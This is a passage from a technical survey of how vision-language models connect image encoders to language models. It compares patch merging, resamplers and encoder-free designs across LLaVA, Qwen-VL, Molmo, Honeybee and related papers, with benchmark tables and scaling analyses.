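| VL-RewardBench (judging answers) | 46.7 | 49.7 |
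| SEED-Bench-2-Plus (charts, maps, web pages) | 69.2 | 70.9 |
| OCRBench | 82.9 | 84.2 |
| PixMo-Count (counting) | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| MMBench in Chinese | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 68.1 | 68.5 |
| SEED-Bench, images | 77.3 | 77.5 |

The only large gap is in the first row. When MMMU-Pro gives the question as ordinary text, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 is slightly ahead, 37.4 to 36.3, so it probably has trouble reading the question from the image rather than with the subject matter. The 4-billion-parameter version does just as well in the first row, at 25.4, so a larger language model didn't help there.

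The 4-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 beats the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on all 27 benchmarks, but it has a larger and newer language model. When the developers used the same language model as Qwen2.5-VL, their model won on 17 of the 27. If the benchmarks were independent, two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. So the open recipe roughly matched Qwen2.5-VL, which is still impressive on this budget.

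### From captions to better sources

The original LLaVA's instructions could contain only what annotators had recorded or what GPT-4 made up. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Visual Instruction Tuning with Synthesized Image-Dialogue Data*, point out that COCO has few cartoons and that no existing dataset taught models to explain visual jokes. They had ChatGPT write a prompt for an image generator, such as one describing a giraffe in a narrow corridor, and a dialogue about the resulting picture. This lets them choose the subject, but the dialogue still comes from text, so it will be wrong wherever the generator doesn't follow the prompt.

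ShareGPT4V consists of captions written by models that were given the image. According to *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4V wrote the first 100,000, and a captioning model trained on them extended the set to 1.2 million. Such captions can include visible details that human annotators left out, but they also pass on GPT-4V's mistakes. When Deitke and colleagues pretrained Molmo on 158,000 images from ShareGPT4V and a similar GPT-4o set, it averaged 74.9 on their benchmarks, the same as with no caption pretraining.

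For **PixMo**, the data behind Molmo, human annotators instead described 712,000 images aloud, for at least 60 or 90 seconds each, because people tend to mention only a few obvious things when they type. A text-only language model turned the transcripts into captions averaging 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO. The recordings also show that nobody pasted in another model's answer. When training included all of these captions, the model averaged 76.9 across the benchmarks.

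**Cambrian-7M** is a selection of 7.1 million examples, balanced across sources, from a collection of about 10 million. Mixtures like this include tasks that captions of photographs can't teach, such as reading a table. **FineVision** combines more than 200 public sources into 24.3 million examples. Wiedmann and colleagues trained the same 460-million-parameter model separately on Cambrian-7M, FineVision, The Cauldron (from Hugging Face's Idefics2 project) and the data of the first LLaVA-OneVision, and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks.

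| Mixture | Images | Examples | Answer tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5M | 3.9M | 1.0B | 35.9 |
| The Cauldron | 2.0M | 1.8M | 0.3B | 38.9 |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4M | 7.1M | 0.8B | 44.6 |
| FineVision | 17.3M | 24.3M | 9.5B | 49.6 |

The benchmarks contain 1.0% of FineVision's images and 2.2–3.1% of the other datasets' images. Removing these images lowered FineVision's score by 1.6 points and the others' by 2.7 to 3.7, so leaked test images don't explain FineVision's lead.

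FineVision still includes LLaVA's original instructions, but they make up less than 1% of its examples. More than a third of the examples have no image. Two of its 185 subsets, one of documents and one of object detection, supply over half of the answer tokens. Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Molmo2* that long answers can dominate training in this way and make short answers worse. For most tasks, they weight each example by 4/√n, where n is the number of answer tokens.

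### Quantity against quality

More data usually helped in these experiments, but with diminishing returns. The first 178,000 PixMo images raised Molmo's average from 74.9 to 76.3, and the next 534,000 raised it only to 76.9. The Cauldron did better than LLaVA-OneVision's data despite having fewer than half as many examples, and its images were more varied by Wiedmann and colleagues' measures.

The clearest evidence on quality comes from an experiment in which Deitke and colleagues kept the PixMo images but had GPT-4o write the captions. The average was 77.5, slightly higher than with the human captions, so the ShareGPT captions can't have done poorly simply because a machine wrote them. Deitke and colleagues credit newer versions of GPT and the variety of their own images. The experiment doesn't separate the two, but the benefit of concept balancing also suggests that the choice of images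 matters.

Wiedmann and colleagues tried to filter out bad examples from FineVision by having language models rate every exchange from 1 to 5 on formatting, relevance, how much the question depends on the image, and how well the image supports it. Keeping only highly rated exchanges generally didn't improve results, and when they filtered on all four ratings together, the full set still did best. Because other researchers have reported gains from more elaborate selection, Wiedmann and colleagues conclude only that these ratings make poor filters.

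The measured quality of instruction data also depends on how the model is evaluated. PixMo includes 162,000 question-answer pairs that people wrote with help from a text-only language model, correcting its answer until they accepted it. Leaving these pairs out hardly changed Molmo's benchmark average (76.8), but human judges then preferred its answers to the full model's only 40% of the time. With only academic datasets, they preferred its answers 17% of the time.

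PixMo also has 214,000 pairs that a language model wrote from captions alone. This is LLaVA's original method, applied to much better captions. Removing these pairs made no difference to either measure. The average was 77.0, and the judges were evenly split.

### Training on boxes and points

A caption can mention a cup without giving its location. LLaVA-1.5 was already trained on 134,000 examples with box coordinates, and PixMo has 2.3 million questions answered with points, on 223,000 images. An annotator names something in the image and clicks on every instance of it, which is much faster than drawing boxes. Some questions are about things that aren't in the image, so that the model learns not to point at something every time.

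Molmo writes points as ordinary text, with coordinates from 0 to 100, so it needs no new output layer. It can also count by pointing to each object in turn. Deitke and colleagues tested this with models fine-tuned only on pointing and counting data:

| What the model writes | CountBenchQA | PixMo-Count |
|---|---|---|
| Points, then the count | 89.4 | 86.3 |
| Count only | 87.9 | 80.2 |
| Count, then points | 81.5 | 77.6 |
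| The right number of random points, then the count | 85.9 | 76.3 |

Random points give the model just as much extra text to compute with, but they do worse than no points. The benefit must therefore come from locating the objects first. Points ordered from top to bottom and left to right worked much better than unordered ones (86.3 against 74.1 on PixMo-Count), perhaps because a fixed order makes it easier to keep track of which objects remain.

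Coordinates also help a model use a computer, because it has to click in the right place. FineVision includes screenshots with such actions. After the same extra training on screenshots, Wiedmann and colleagues' small model trained on FineVision scored 0.48 on ScreenSpot-V2, a test of finding items on a screen, compared with 0.24 for a model of the same size and design trained on other data. FineVision already contained those extra screenshots, so its model had trained on them more.

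For Molmo2, Clark and colleagues moved image pointing into the first training stage, where it makes up 30% of the mixture, and found that pointing became better and more stable. They also collected points and object tracks for video.

*LLaVA-OneVision-2* (An, Xie and colleagues, 2026), released in May 2026, keeps the two-layer MLP and reuses the captions and instructions of version 1.5 together with FineVision. It adds about 8 million video captions, 4 million spatial questions, and Molmo2's video points and tracks. For long videos, its new encoder can concentrate on the parts of the picture that change.

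| Average score, 8B models | Version 1.5 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Images and documents (11 tests) | 80.0 | 79.7 |
| Spatial reasoning (11 tests) | 51.1 | 63.5 |
| Tracking objects in video (4 tests) | 8.2 | 48.0 |

An and colleagues plausibly attribute the spatial gains to the spatial and tracking data, but they don't test the data's effect separately from the new encoder's. Much of the spatial gain comes from two tests, CrossPoint (15.9 to 61.9) and TraceSpatial-3D (1.0 to 31.0). Version 1.5's very low score on TraceSpatial-3D suggests that it had never learned the task or the answer format. Version 2 does worse than version 1.5 on infographics, scoring 74.4 on InfoVQA against 79.1.

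## Qwen-VL to Qwen3-VL: from learned queries to merged patches

Alibaba's Qwen team has released a series of open vision-language models since 2023. The first model's adapter used learned queries, as Flamingo and BLIP-2 do. A year later the team switched to patch merging, which LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 also uses.

### Learned queries in Qwen-VL

*Qwen-VL* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a much simpler resampler than the Q-Former. It has one cross-attention layer, in which 256 learned queries attend to the vectors from the image encoder. It has about 80 million parameters, no text component and no pretraining stage of its own. The team first trained it together with the encoder on 1.4 billion image-text pairs, keeping the language model frozen, and then trained the whole model. They chose a resampler because long image sequences take a lot of computation to process.

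Compression can lose information about where things are, so Qwen-VL adds two-dimensional position encodings to the queries and keys. This seems to have worked. Qwen-VL scored 89.4 on RefCOCO, which tests locating described objects, while the Q-Former in the DeCo paper scored 15.1. Qwen-VL was also trained on about 21 million examples with box coordinates, so the position encodings don't explain the whole difference, but a resampler can clearly preserve locations with enough of the right training.

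Bai and colleagues chose the number of queries by comparing training losses, not benchmark scores, on 224-pixel images, which gave 256 patch vectors. Fewer queries did better in the first 50 steps, but later, having too few or too many slowed learning. They settled on 256 because the next training stage used 448-pixel images with 1,024 patch vectors, and fewer queries would have lost more information.

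### Four patches into one token

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-VL*, replaced the queries with a small MLP that turns each 2×2 block of patch vectors into one visual token. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives more detail. With f as the MLP's nonlinear function, each token is

h = W₂ · f(W₁ · [p₁; p₂; p₃; p₄] + b₁) + b₂

Each patch vector has 1,280 numbers, so the four joined end to end have 5,120. The output token has 2,048 numbers in the 3-billion-parameter model, 3,584 in the 7-billion one and 8,192 in the 72-billion one. In the two smaller models, the output token is shorter than the four joined vectors it replaces, so merging may lose some information.

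Wang and colleagues merge patches to reduce the number of tokens, but the learned queries had already achieved the same fourfold reduction at 448 pixels. The paper's description of the architecture gives no reason for dropping them. The Qwen2.5-VL report adds that merging is a flexible way to compress sequences of varying length. This flexibility is probably the main reason for the change, because Qwen2-VL was also the first model in the series to accept images at their original size.

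### An icon and a page of text

Qwen-VL resized every image to a 448-pixel square. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL keep the image's shape and roughly its size. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, rounds each side to a multiple of 28 pixels so that the 14-pixel patches divide evenly into 2×2 blocks. Take a small icon and an A4 page scanned at 150 dots per inch:

| | Icon | Page |
|---|---|---|
| Original size in pixels | 112 × 112 | 1240 × 1754 |
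| Size after rounding | 112 × 112 | 1232 × 1764 |
| Patches | 8 × 8 = 64 | 88 × 126 = 11,088 |
| Tokens after merging | 16 | 2,772 |
| Tokens in Qwen-VL | 256 | 256 |

Qwen-VL uses 16 times as many tokens for the icon as merging would, and less than a tenth as many for the page. The page also loses detail before it reaches Qwen-VL's adapter. Shrinking the scan to 448 pixels reduces ten-point type from about 21 pixels high to about five, and no adapter could restore the letters. Keeping them requires much more computation, since attention among 2,772 tokens takes about 117 times as much as attention among 256.

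In practice the system also enforces a minimum and maximum size. For their tests, Wang and colleagues set a minimum of 100 tokens, so the system would enlarge the icon. They compared variable sizes with fixed numbers of tokens, using the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Tokens per image | InfoVQA | RealWorldQA | OCRBench | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.9 | 56.5 | 572 | 53.3 |
| 576 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 828 | 52.8 |
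| 1,600 | 75.0 | 69.5 | 824 | 52.9 |
| 3,136 | 77.3 | 70.6 | 786 | 53.4 |
| Variable, 1,924 on average | 75.9 | 70.1 | 866 | 53.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that image size makes only a small difference, which is hard to reconcile with the 48-point range on InfoVQA. The results better support their other conclusion, that variable sizes come close to the best fixed setting on every test while using far fewer tokens than the largest one. They suspect that enlarging OCRBench's many tiny images too much makes them unlike anything in the training data. The MMMU score hardly changes even with 64 tokens, so fine visual detail can't matter much for the questions this model gets right.

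Large images also slow the encoder, which processes all 11,088 patches of the page before merging. In Qwen2.5-VL, 28 of the encoder's 32 layers restrict attention to windows of 8×8 patches, so the computation in those layers grows in proportion to the number of patches, not its square. Bai and colleagues had tried windows for the first Qwen-VL and rejected them. At 448 pixels, windows clearly raised the training loss and cut the time per step from ten seconds to nine. At 896 pixels, they cut it from 60 seconds to 25, which the team still considered too slow.

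### Telling the language model where each token lies

The tokens enter the language model row by row. If every image had 24 tokens per row, the model could learn that the token 24 places later lies directly below. With variable image sizes, the row length changes, so the model needs another way to identify the token below.

Many language models encode position with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query at position m and a key at position n then depends on position only through m − n. Qwen2-VL's vision encoder uses a two-dimensional version, in which each patch's position is given by its row and column.

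For the language model, Wang and colleagues use three position numbers per token, for time, height and width. They call this M-RoPE. A word gets the same number three times, which makes the method identical to ordinary RoPE for text. Suppose three words come before an image of two rows and three columns of tokens. Ignoring the markers around the image, the positions are:

- the words: (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2);
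- the top row of the image: (3, 3, 3), (3, 3, 4) and (3, 3, 5);
- the bottom row: (3, 4, 3), (3, 4, 4) and (3, 4, 5);
- the next word: (6, 6, 6), one more than the highest number so far.

Vertical neighbours differ by one in height however wide the image is. The position numbers also stay small, with the scanned page using up 63 instead of 2,772. Wang and colleagues give this as a second advantage because it helps the model handle sequences longer than those it was trained on.

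In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, M-RoPE raised scores on three video benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 points over ordinary RoPE. On images, the only large gain was on MathVista, a set of illustrated math problems (39.2 to 43.4). DocVQA rose from 82.5 to 82.8 and InfoVQA fell by half a point, so the model with ordinary RoPE apparently had little trouble with page layout even without explicit row and column positions.

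Later versions changed how the position encoding handles video. Qwen2.5-VL ties the time number to seconds, because counting frames doesn't show how fast events happen. Qwen3-VL instead writes the time as text before each group of frames, for example "3.0 seconds". According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the earlier method produced very large, sparse position numbers for long videos and needed training data at many frame rates. Qwen3-VL also spreads time, height and width evenly across low and high frequencies, because giving each its own block of frequencies had hurt long-video understanding.

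### DeepStack: features from several encoder layers

Qwen3-VL keeps the 2×2 merger but uses a new encoder, based on Google's SigLIP-2. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists a patch size of 16 pixels for the 2-billion-parameter version, which would give the scanned page about 2,145 tokens. The first training stage updates only the mergers and uses about 67 billion tokens, far more data than the 558,000 captions used to train LLaVA-1.5's adapter.

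The larger change is DeepStack. The earlier Qwen models use only the encoder's final output, but Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three intermediate layers of the encoder. Each set goes through its own merger, and the model adds the results to its hidden vectors at the image positions in the first three language-model layers:

hₗ ← hₗ + Mergerₗ(Fₗ), for l = 1, 2, 3

Fₗ stands for the patch vectors from one of the three encoder layers. Because this is addition, the sequence does not get longer. The team says it does this to preserve information at every level, from simple visual features to abstract ones. The original *DeepStack* (2024) used the same method for a different purpose, adding vectors from a higher-resolution copy of the image.

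The Qwen team tested DeepStack by training a model with and without it on 200 billion tokens. The model was built on an internal language model with 15 billion parameters, 2 billion of which are active for each token. DeepStack raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 74.7 to 76.0. The gains were largest on OCRBench (81.0 to 83.6), InfoVQA (71.9 to 74.2) and MMStar (55.5 to 57.7), while scores on TextVQA and RealWorldQA barely changed.

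The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) finds that DeepStack made training converge faster but did not meaningfully improve benchmark results, and STEP3-VL-10B, also an open model, doesn't use it. Faster convergence might explain Qwen's gain too. The released Qwen3-VL models trained on more than two trillion tokens, about ten times as many as the models in Qwen's test, so the advantage may have shrunk by the end of training.

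Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, examined how trained models use the DeepStack features. They recoloured a red object blue in 64 photographs, two objects in each, and gave the altered version either to the main input or to the deeper layers only. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, altering the main input changed 81 of 124 answers about the object's colour to blue, while altering the DeepStack features changed none.

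They also replaced the features with zeros and asked GQA questions about objects' attributes. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.2% without the DeepStack features, to 54.5% without the main input and to 31.6% without either. IBM's Granite Vision 4.1, which also feeds visual features into several layers, fell from 73.3% to 51.6% without its deeper inputs, so models with the same general design can differ greatly in how much they rely on the added features. However, these questions mostly concern whole objects, and Qwen's largest gains from DeepStack were on text and charts. The DeepStack features may also have helped the model learn during training, even if the finished model hardly needs them.

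### The Qwen models of 2026

Alibaba released the first Qwen3.5 models in February 2026 (Willison, 2026). According to *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026), Qwen3.5 keeps the patch merger but drops DeepStack. It is unclear why Alibaba removed DeepStack, but the STEP3 result and Du and colleagues' tests both suggest that little would be lost without it.

*Ovis-Embedding* (2026) explains that Qwen3.5 is "natively" multimodal in the sense that it was trained on mixed text, images and video. It still has an encoder and an adapter, and Qwen labels both Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 a "Causal Language Model with Vision Encoder". TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported the next generation's open weights on 4 December, so there probably hasn't been time for outside tests of how the model uses images.

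### Models without a separate encoder

A more radical design removes the encoder and lets the language model process the image itself. Shukor, Fini and colleagues built such models at Apple and call the design early fusion (*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, 2025). They cut the image into patches, as a vision transformer does, and use one learned matrix to map each patch's colour values to a vector of the language model's width. For 14-pixel patches and a width of 2,048, the matrix would have about 1.2 million weights.

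This matrix is the only part of the adapter left. Its output vectors go directly into the sequence with the text, without passing through the encoder layers. The image tokens can all attend to one another, but each word can attend only to what comes before it. The whole model starts from random weights and learns by predicting the next token, so the same layers must learn edges and shapes as well as grammar.

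Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, most with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters, to compare this design with late fusion, in which an image encoder comes first. They trained both kinds from scratch. Prediction error fell with training compute C at almost the same rate, as C^−0.0492 for early fusion and C^−0.0494 for late fusion, so ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11% in either design. Early fusion was slightly better at small sizes, trained faster and used less memory. For the same training compute, its best models also had fewer parameters.

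They then fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion parameters on LLaVA's instruction data. Early fusion averaged 47.6 on five question-answering benchmarks and late fusion averaged 46.8. A version with eight alternative feed-forward networks per layer, where a learned router picks one for each token, reached 48.2. Some of these networks learned to process mostly image tokens and others mostly text, especially in the first and last layers. The model therefore partly recreated the separation between image and text processing that a separate encoder imposes, but learned routing worked better than assigning the networks to images or text in advance.

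The study shows that an encoder has no built-in advantage when everything is trained from scratch. Most developers, however, start from a trained encoder and language model, which they can download. Shukor and colleagues tested part of this approach by starting some early-fusion models from a trained language model, though not a trained encoder. Models that started with random weights caught up with these on image captions within 100 billion training tokens, but might need up to a trillion to catch up on text and on web pages that mix text and images.

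Resolution is the other obstacle, because without merging, the scanned page would take up 11,088 positions in the language model, four times as many as in Qwen2.5-VL. Shukor and colleagues used only 224-pixel images and acknowledge that larger ones may require new methods.

A newer comparison is less favourable to encoder-free models. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), a model with an encoder trained from scratch averaged 44.4 on 16 visual benchmarks, while an encoder-free model averaged 39.0. The gap was largest on reading tasks, where the encoder-free model scored 18.0 against 35.6 on DocVQA and 36.2 against 50.4 on TextVQA. Shukor and colleagues had found early fusion slightly ahead on TextVQA, but they didn't test documents. The encoder-free model did a little better on text-only tests, averaging 50.7 against 49.7.

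## LLaVA-UHD v4: adapters compared under equal conditions

Alibaba replaced learned queries with merged patches without much explanation, and experiments by other groups gave conflicting results. *Honeybee* (Cha, Kang and colleagues, 2023) credits large gains to adapters that keep neighbouring patches together. *MM1* (McKinzie, Gan and colleagues, 2024) found that the type of adapter matters little compared with image resolution and the number of visual tokens. Flamingo's developers had found a resampler better than an MLP, though in a model built on cross-attention. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared a resampler with patch merging using the same networks, data and token counts. Merging had the higher average every time, though sometimes only narrowly.

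### Honeybee and MM1

Cha and colleagues, at the Korean company Kakao Brain, noticed that a resampler's queries drew mostly on a few prominent regions. In one photograph the queries concentrated on a man and gave little weight to the meals, the cups and the people in the background. They designed two adapters that reduce the number of tokens but tie each token to a place in the image. The C-Abstractor runs convolutions (small filters that combine each vector with its neighbours) over the grid of patches, averages the result down to a smaller grid and applies more convolutions. The D-Abstractor keeps learned queries, but each one collects vectors from learned positions near its own reference point in the image.

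They tested these designs with a frozen CLIP encoder, which gives 256 patch vectors at 224 pixels, and a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, which they trained along with the adapter in the second stage. In the table, the spatial score averages six tasks about where things are. The general score averages the percentages of the maximum score on MMBench, the perception part of MME, and the multiple-choice test SEED-Bench.

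| Adapter | Tokens | Spatial | General | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear projection | 256 | 52.6 | 70.0 | 3.04 |
| Resampler | 144 | 43.9 | 64.2 | 2.28 |
| Resampler | 256 | 45.6 | 67.2 | 3.12 |
| C-Abstractor | 144 | 53.5 | 70.6 | 2.23 |
| C-Abstractor | 256 | 56.3 | 71.6 | 3.07 |

The resampler does poorly even with 256 tokens, one for every patch, where it doesn't need to compress anything. A single matrix beats it by seven points on the spatial tasks and by almost three on the general tests. On MME's position questions, which have a maximum score of 200, the 256-token resampler scored 73.3 and the matrix 140. A model that always answers yes would score 50. Some of these tasks have very few questions, though. The 256-token resampler came first on physical relations in MMBench, but the scores there differ in steps of about four points, which implies only about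 two dozen questions.

McKinzie and colleagues at Apple compared three adapters: averaging followed by a linear projection, a resampler, and Honeybee's C-Abstractor. Each produced 64 or 144 tokens from images of 224 or 336 pixels, for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Scores on eight captioning and question-answering benchmarks rose with more tokens and higher resolution, but no adapter was conclusively better. After instruction tuning, all three did about equally well at 336 pixels and 144 tokens.

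Resolution had a clearer effect. In runs with a 2.9-billion-parameter language model and four examples in the prompt, going from 224 to 336 pixels raised the average from 58.7 to 62.4. Doubling the size of the encoder at 336 pixels added only 0.2. McKinzie and colleagues chose the C-Abstractor with 144 tokens for the finished models, but wrote that the architecture "seems to matter less".

The disagreement comes partly from the tests, since three of MM1's eight benchmarks test captioning and none is devoted to location, where Honeybee's gaps were largest. But the resampler also trailed the C-Abstractor by 6.4 points on Honeybee's general tests, so the choice of benchmarks can't fully explain it. The amount of training may also matter, because a resampler might eventually learn the locality that is built into a convolution. Assuming the team's usual batch size, Honeybee's comparison runs used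 about 13 million image-text pairs before instruction tuning, while MM1 drew on a collection of over two billion.

### The same data and token counts for both

Fang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, connected Google's SigLIP 2 encoder to Alibaba's Qwen3 language model. Their MLP adapter merges patches as Qwen2-VL does, by joining the vectors of each 2×2 or 4×4 block and then projecting them. The resampler they compare it with outputs the same number of tokens, so both designs produce one token for every 4 or 16 patches. They also train the encoder, whereas Honeybee keeps its encoder frozen.

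Each score below is an average over eight benchmarks: MMMU, MathVista, MMBench in English and in Chinese, MMStar, OCRBench, AI2D (science diagrams) and HallusionBench (visual illusions and misleading questions).

| Patches per token | Training samples | Resampler | MLP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4M | 65.51 | 69.10 | 3.59 |
| 4 | 8M | 64.80 | 71.73 | 6.93 |
| 16 | 4M | 65.87 | 66.64 | 0.77 |
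| 16 | 8M | 67.66 | 68.84 | 1.18 |
| 16 | 16M | 70.39 | 70.81 | 0.42 |

The paper's text gives 3.3 and 6.7 for the first two gaps. Those figures match its appendix, where every average is 1.5 to 1.8 points higher, and the paper doesn't explain why. The individual benchmark scores below also come from the appendix.

With four patches per token, the MLP scored higher on every benchmark at both data sizes. With 8 million samples, its lead was 14.9 points on OCRBench and 9.5 on MathVista, but only 2.4 on MMMU. The evidence for the MLP is much weaker with 16 patches per token. At 16 million samples, it led on four benchmarks, tied on three and lost on HallusionBench by 2.8 points. Fang and colleagues give one score per setting with no margin of error, and a gap of 0.42 could easily disappear in a second run.

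The resampler scored lower with one token for every four patches than with one for every 16, at both data sizes. With the larger number of tokens, it also got slightly worse when the data doubled, almost entirely because its OCRBench score fell from 73.9 to 68.7. A larger set of tokens can hold everything that a smaller set holds, so the resampler apparently failed to learn to use the extra ones.

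The training recipe may partly explain the gap between the two adapters. Fang and colleagues used the same recipe for both, and settings that suit an MLP may not suit a resampler. Cha and colleagues, for example, cut the learning rate to a third for the D-Abstractor. Tuning the settings separately for each adapter might narrow the gap.

### Whether spatial order explains the gap

Fang and colleagues attribute the MLP's lead to spatial order. Merged tokens have this order from the start, as DeCo's averaged tokens do, while a resampler has to learn it. They rule out a lack of capacity because the resampler lost by the most at higher token counts, where it had more parameters.

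In Honeybee, Cha and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by changing the adapters piece by piece. All the versions below return 144 tokens, and the score is the general average used earlier.

| Adapter | Score |
|---|---|
| Resampler | 64.2 |
| Resampler with position embeddings on the patches | 64.4 |
| D-Abstractor | 69.7 |
| D-Abstractor without evenly spaced reference points | 68.7 |
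| Plain 3×3 convolutions | 65.0 |
| ConvNeXt blocks (a newer convolutional design) | 68.1 |
| ResNet blocks (C-Abstractor) | 70.6 |

Position embeddings give the queries information about where each patch lies, but they hardly help. Tying each query to a location in the image, as the D-Abstractor does, recovers most of the difference. So far this supports the explanation.

The plain convolutions keep neighbouring patches together just as strictly as the ResNet blocks, but they score 5.6 points lower and barely beat the resampler, so keeping patches in order is not enough. A ResNet block adds its input to its output, which lets the original patch vectors pass through even while the filters are still random. This may make the adapter much easier to train. Gröger and colleagues' experiments with the PORTAL formula also suggested that ease of training was the main advantage of an MLP over a matrix.

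### More data, and a resampler that wins

If a resampler has to learn what patch merging has built in, more data should close the gap between them. Fang and colleagues say the gap narrows as the training data grows, but their scores don't show a steady trend. With 16 patches per token, the gap goes from 0.77 to 1.18 to 0.42, and with four patches per token, it nearly doubles. They trained MLP models on up to 64 million samples but report no resampler results beyond 16 million. MM1's result suggests that the difference could vanish with enough training, at least for captions and everyday questions.

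A paper from June 2026 reaches the opposite conclusion with far less data. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Resampler*, at the carmaker Li Auto and East China Normal University, run three resamplers side by side. They assign each query an anchor point, with the anchors spread evenly over the image, and change the attention formula to

softmax(QKᵀ/√c + βB)V

where c is the length of the query vectors. B is 0 for patches inside a square window around the query's anchor and −1 for patches outside it. A patch outside the window therefore gets e^−β times the weight it would otherwise have relative to those inside. The main version uses windows 2, 6 and 24 patches wide, on a grid of 24×24, and a small network combines the three results for each token.

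The comparison used LLaVA-1.5's data, a frozen CLIP encoder and a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. Scores are percentages of LLaVA-1.5's results with all 576 tokens, averaged over ten benchmarks. TokenPacker, an earlier adapter, shrinks the grid of patches and lets each resulting token attend only to its own block of the original patches.

| Adapter | 144 tokens | 64 tokens | 36 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
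| Patch merging | 96.9 | 94.2 | 91.6 |
| C-Abstractor | 95.9 | 94.2 | 94.0 |
| Learned queries (MQT-LLaVA) | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.7 |
| TokenPacker | 100.3 | 97.6 | 97.4 |
| MS-Resampler | 101.2 | 100.1 | 99.3 |

Even ordinary learned queries do slightly better than patch merging here, and the C-Abstractor, which did best in Honeybee, comes last at 144 tokens. Window size also makes little difference. With a single resampler, the average over eight benchmarks stayed between 99.6% and 100.0% as the window widened from 2 patches to 24. The widest window covers all or nearly all of the image for queries anchored near the centre, but only about a third for those in the corners. That version still reached 99.7%, against 97.1% for patch merging on the same tests. This is evidence against the idea that a resampler does worse because it doesn't take account of where patches are. It isn't decisive, because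 the anchors still make many queries favour nearby patches.

The percentages make the new adapter look slightly better than it is. MMStar contributes heavily because a rise from 31.9 to 33.9 counts as a 6% gain, but its questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25. At 144 tokens, MS-Resampler scores lower than the full model on TextVQA (57.2 against 58.2), MME (1453 against 1511) and SEED-Bench (65.2 against 66.1).

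The two 2026 papers trained very different models. The MS-Resampler model scored 301 out of 1,000 on OCRBench and LLaVA-1.5 scored 297, so neither could read much text, and compression had little reading ability to damage. The models in Fang and colleagues' comparison scored the equivalent of 687 to 836, and their resampler lost more on OCRBench than on any other benchmark. The small training set may also have hurt patch merging. To get 36 tokens, patch merging joins every 16 CLIP vectors into one vector of 16,384 numbers, and LLaVA-1.5's 558,000 captions may be too few to train a matrix that wide.

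Patch merging is the safer choice on this evidence for a model that has to read documents and has millions of training samples. A well-designed resampler does at least as well on questions about photographs when compression is strong. None of these papers reports results for MS-Resampler at Fang and colleagues' scale, so its advantage could shrink there.

### What a visual token costs

A language model's computation is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of tokens. In Honeybee's timings, going from 64 to 400 tokens with the C-Abstractor raised the time per training step almost linearly from 1.65 to 4.15 seconds, or about 7 milliseconds per extra token on top of a fixed 1.2 seconds. The adapter's own size hardly matters. At 256 tokens, the step times of the 105-million-parameter resampler and the 4-million-parameter linear projection differed by less than 3%.

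In the MS-Resampler experiments, reducing the tokens from 576 to 144 cut the computation from 3.82 trillion operations to 0.94 trillion. Training time fell proportionally less, from 102 hours to 74, presumably because running the encoder and processing the text take as long as before.

A developer can also save computation by using a smaller language model. Li, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters*, measured which saving does less harm. They trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with anything from 576 visual tokens down to one, using a variant of TokenPacker to compress, and fitted the formula

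error = (A / N^α) · (B / V^β) + D

N is the number of parameters in the language model, V is the number of visual tokens, and D is the error that remains however large N and V become. On nine benchmarks, mostly of visual reasoning, α was 0.077 and β was 0.015. Doubling the size of the language model therefore removes about 5% of the error above D, and doubling the number of visual tokens removes about 1%. The formula, fitted on models of up to 7 billion parameters, predicted the 14-billion-parameter model's results to within 2%.

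Suppose the budget fixes the product N · V, as it does when the question stays the same and the system can store its processed form. Replacing V with budget/N makes the avoidable error proportional to N^−(α−β). Since α is larger than β, the error keeps falling as the language model grows, and the best choice is the largest affordable model with a single visual token. If the model also has to process Q tokens of text each time, the cost is N · (Q + V), and the minimum lies at

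V = βQ / (α − β)

For a question of 50 tokens this gives about 12 visual tokens, close to the paper's estimate of 16.

### Why reading is the exception

Li, Goyal and colleagues repeated the fit on DocVQA and TextVQA, which both require reading, and found an α of 0.029 and a β of 0.048. Because β is larger than α here, the advice reverses, and it is better to use as many visual tokens as possible with a smaller language model.

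This is likely because text is hard to guess. Once the visual tokens identify a dog on a beach, a language model can infer many other details of the photograph from general knowledge, but it can't infer the seventh digit of an invoice number from the other digits, so the visual tokens have to encode every digit.

Scores of individual models show the same pattern. These come from a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna whose adapter adds a summary of the user's question to the patch vectors before compressing them. The first row is ordinary LLaVA-1.5.

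| Visual tokens | VQAv2 | GQA | ScienceQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 78.5 | 62.0 | 66.8 | 58.2 |
| 36 | 75.8 | 60.5 | 70.6 | 53.3 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 70.7 | 51.3 |
| 4 | 70.6 | 56.5 | 68.6 | 48.7 |
| 1 | 67.3 | 53.5 | 69.9 | 46.8 |
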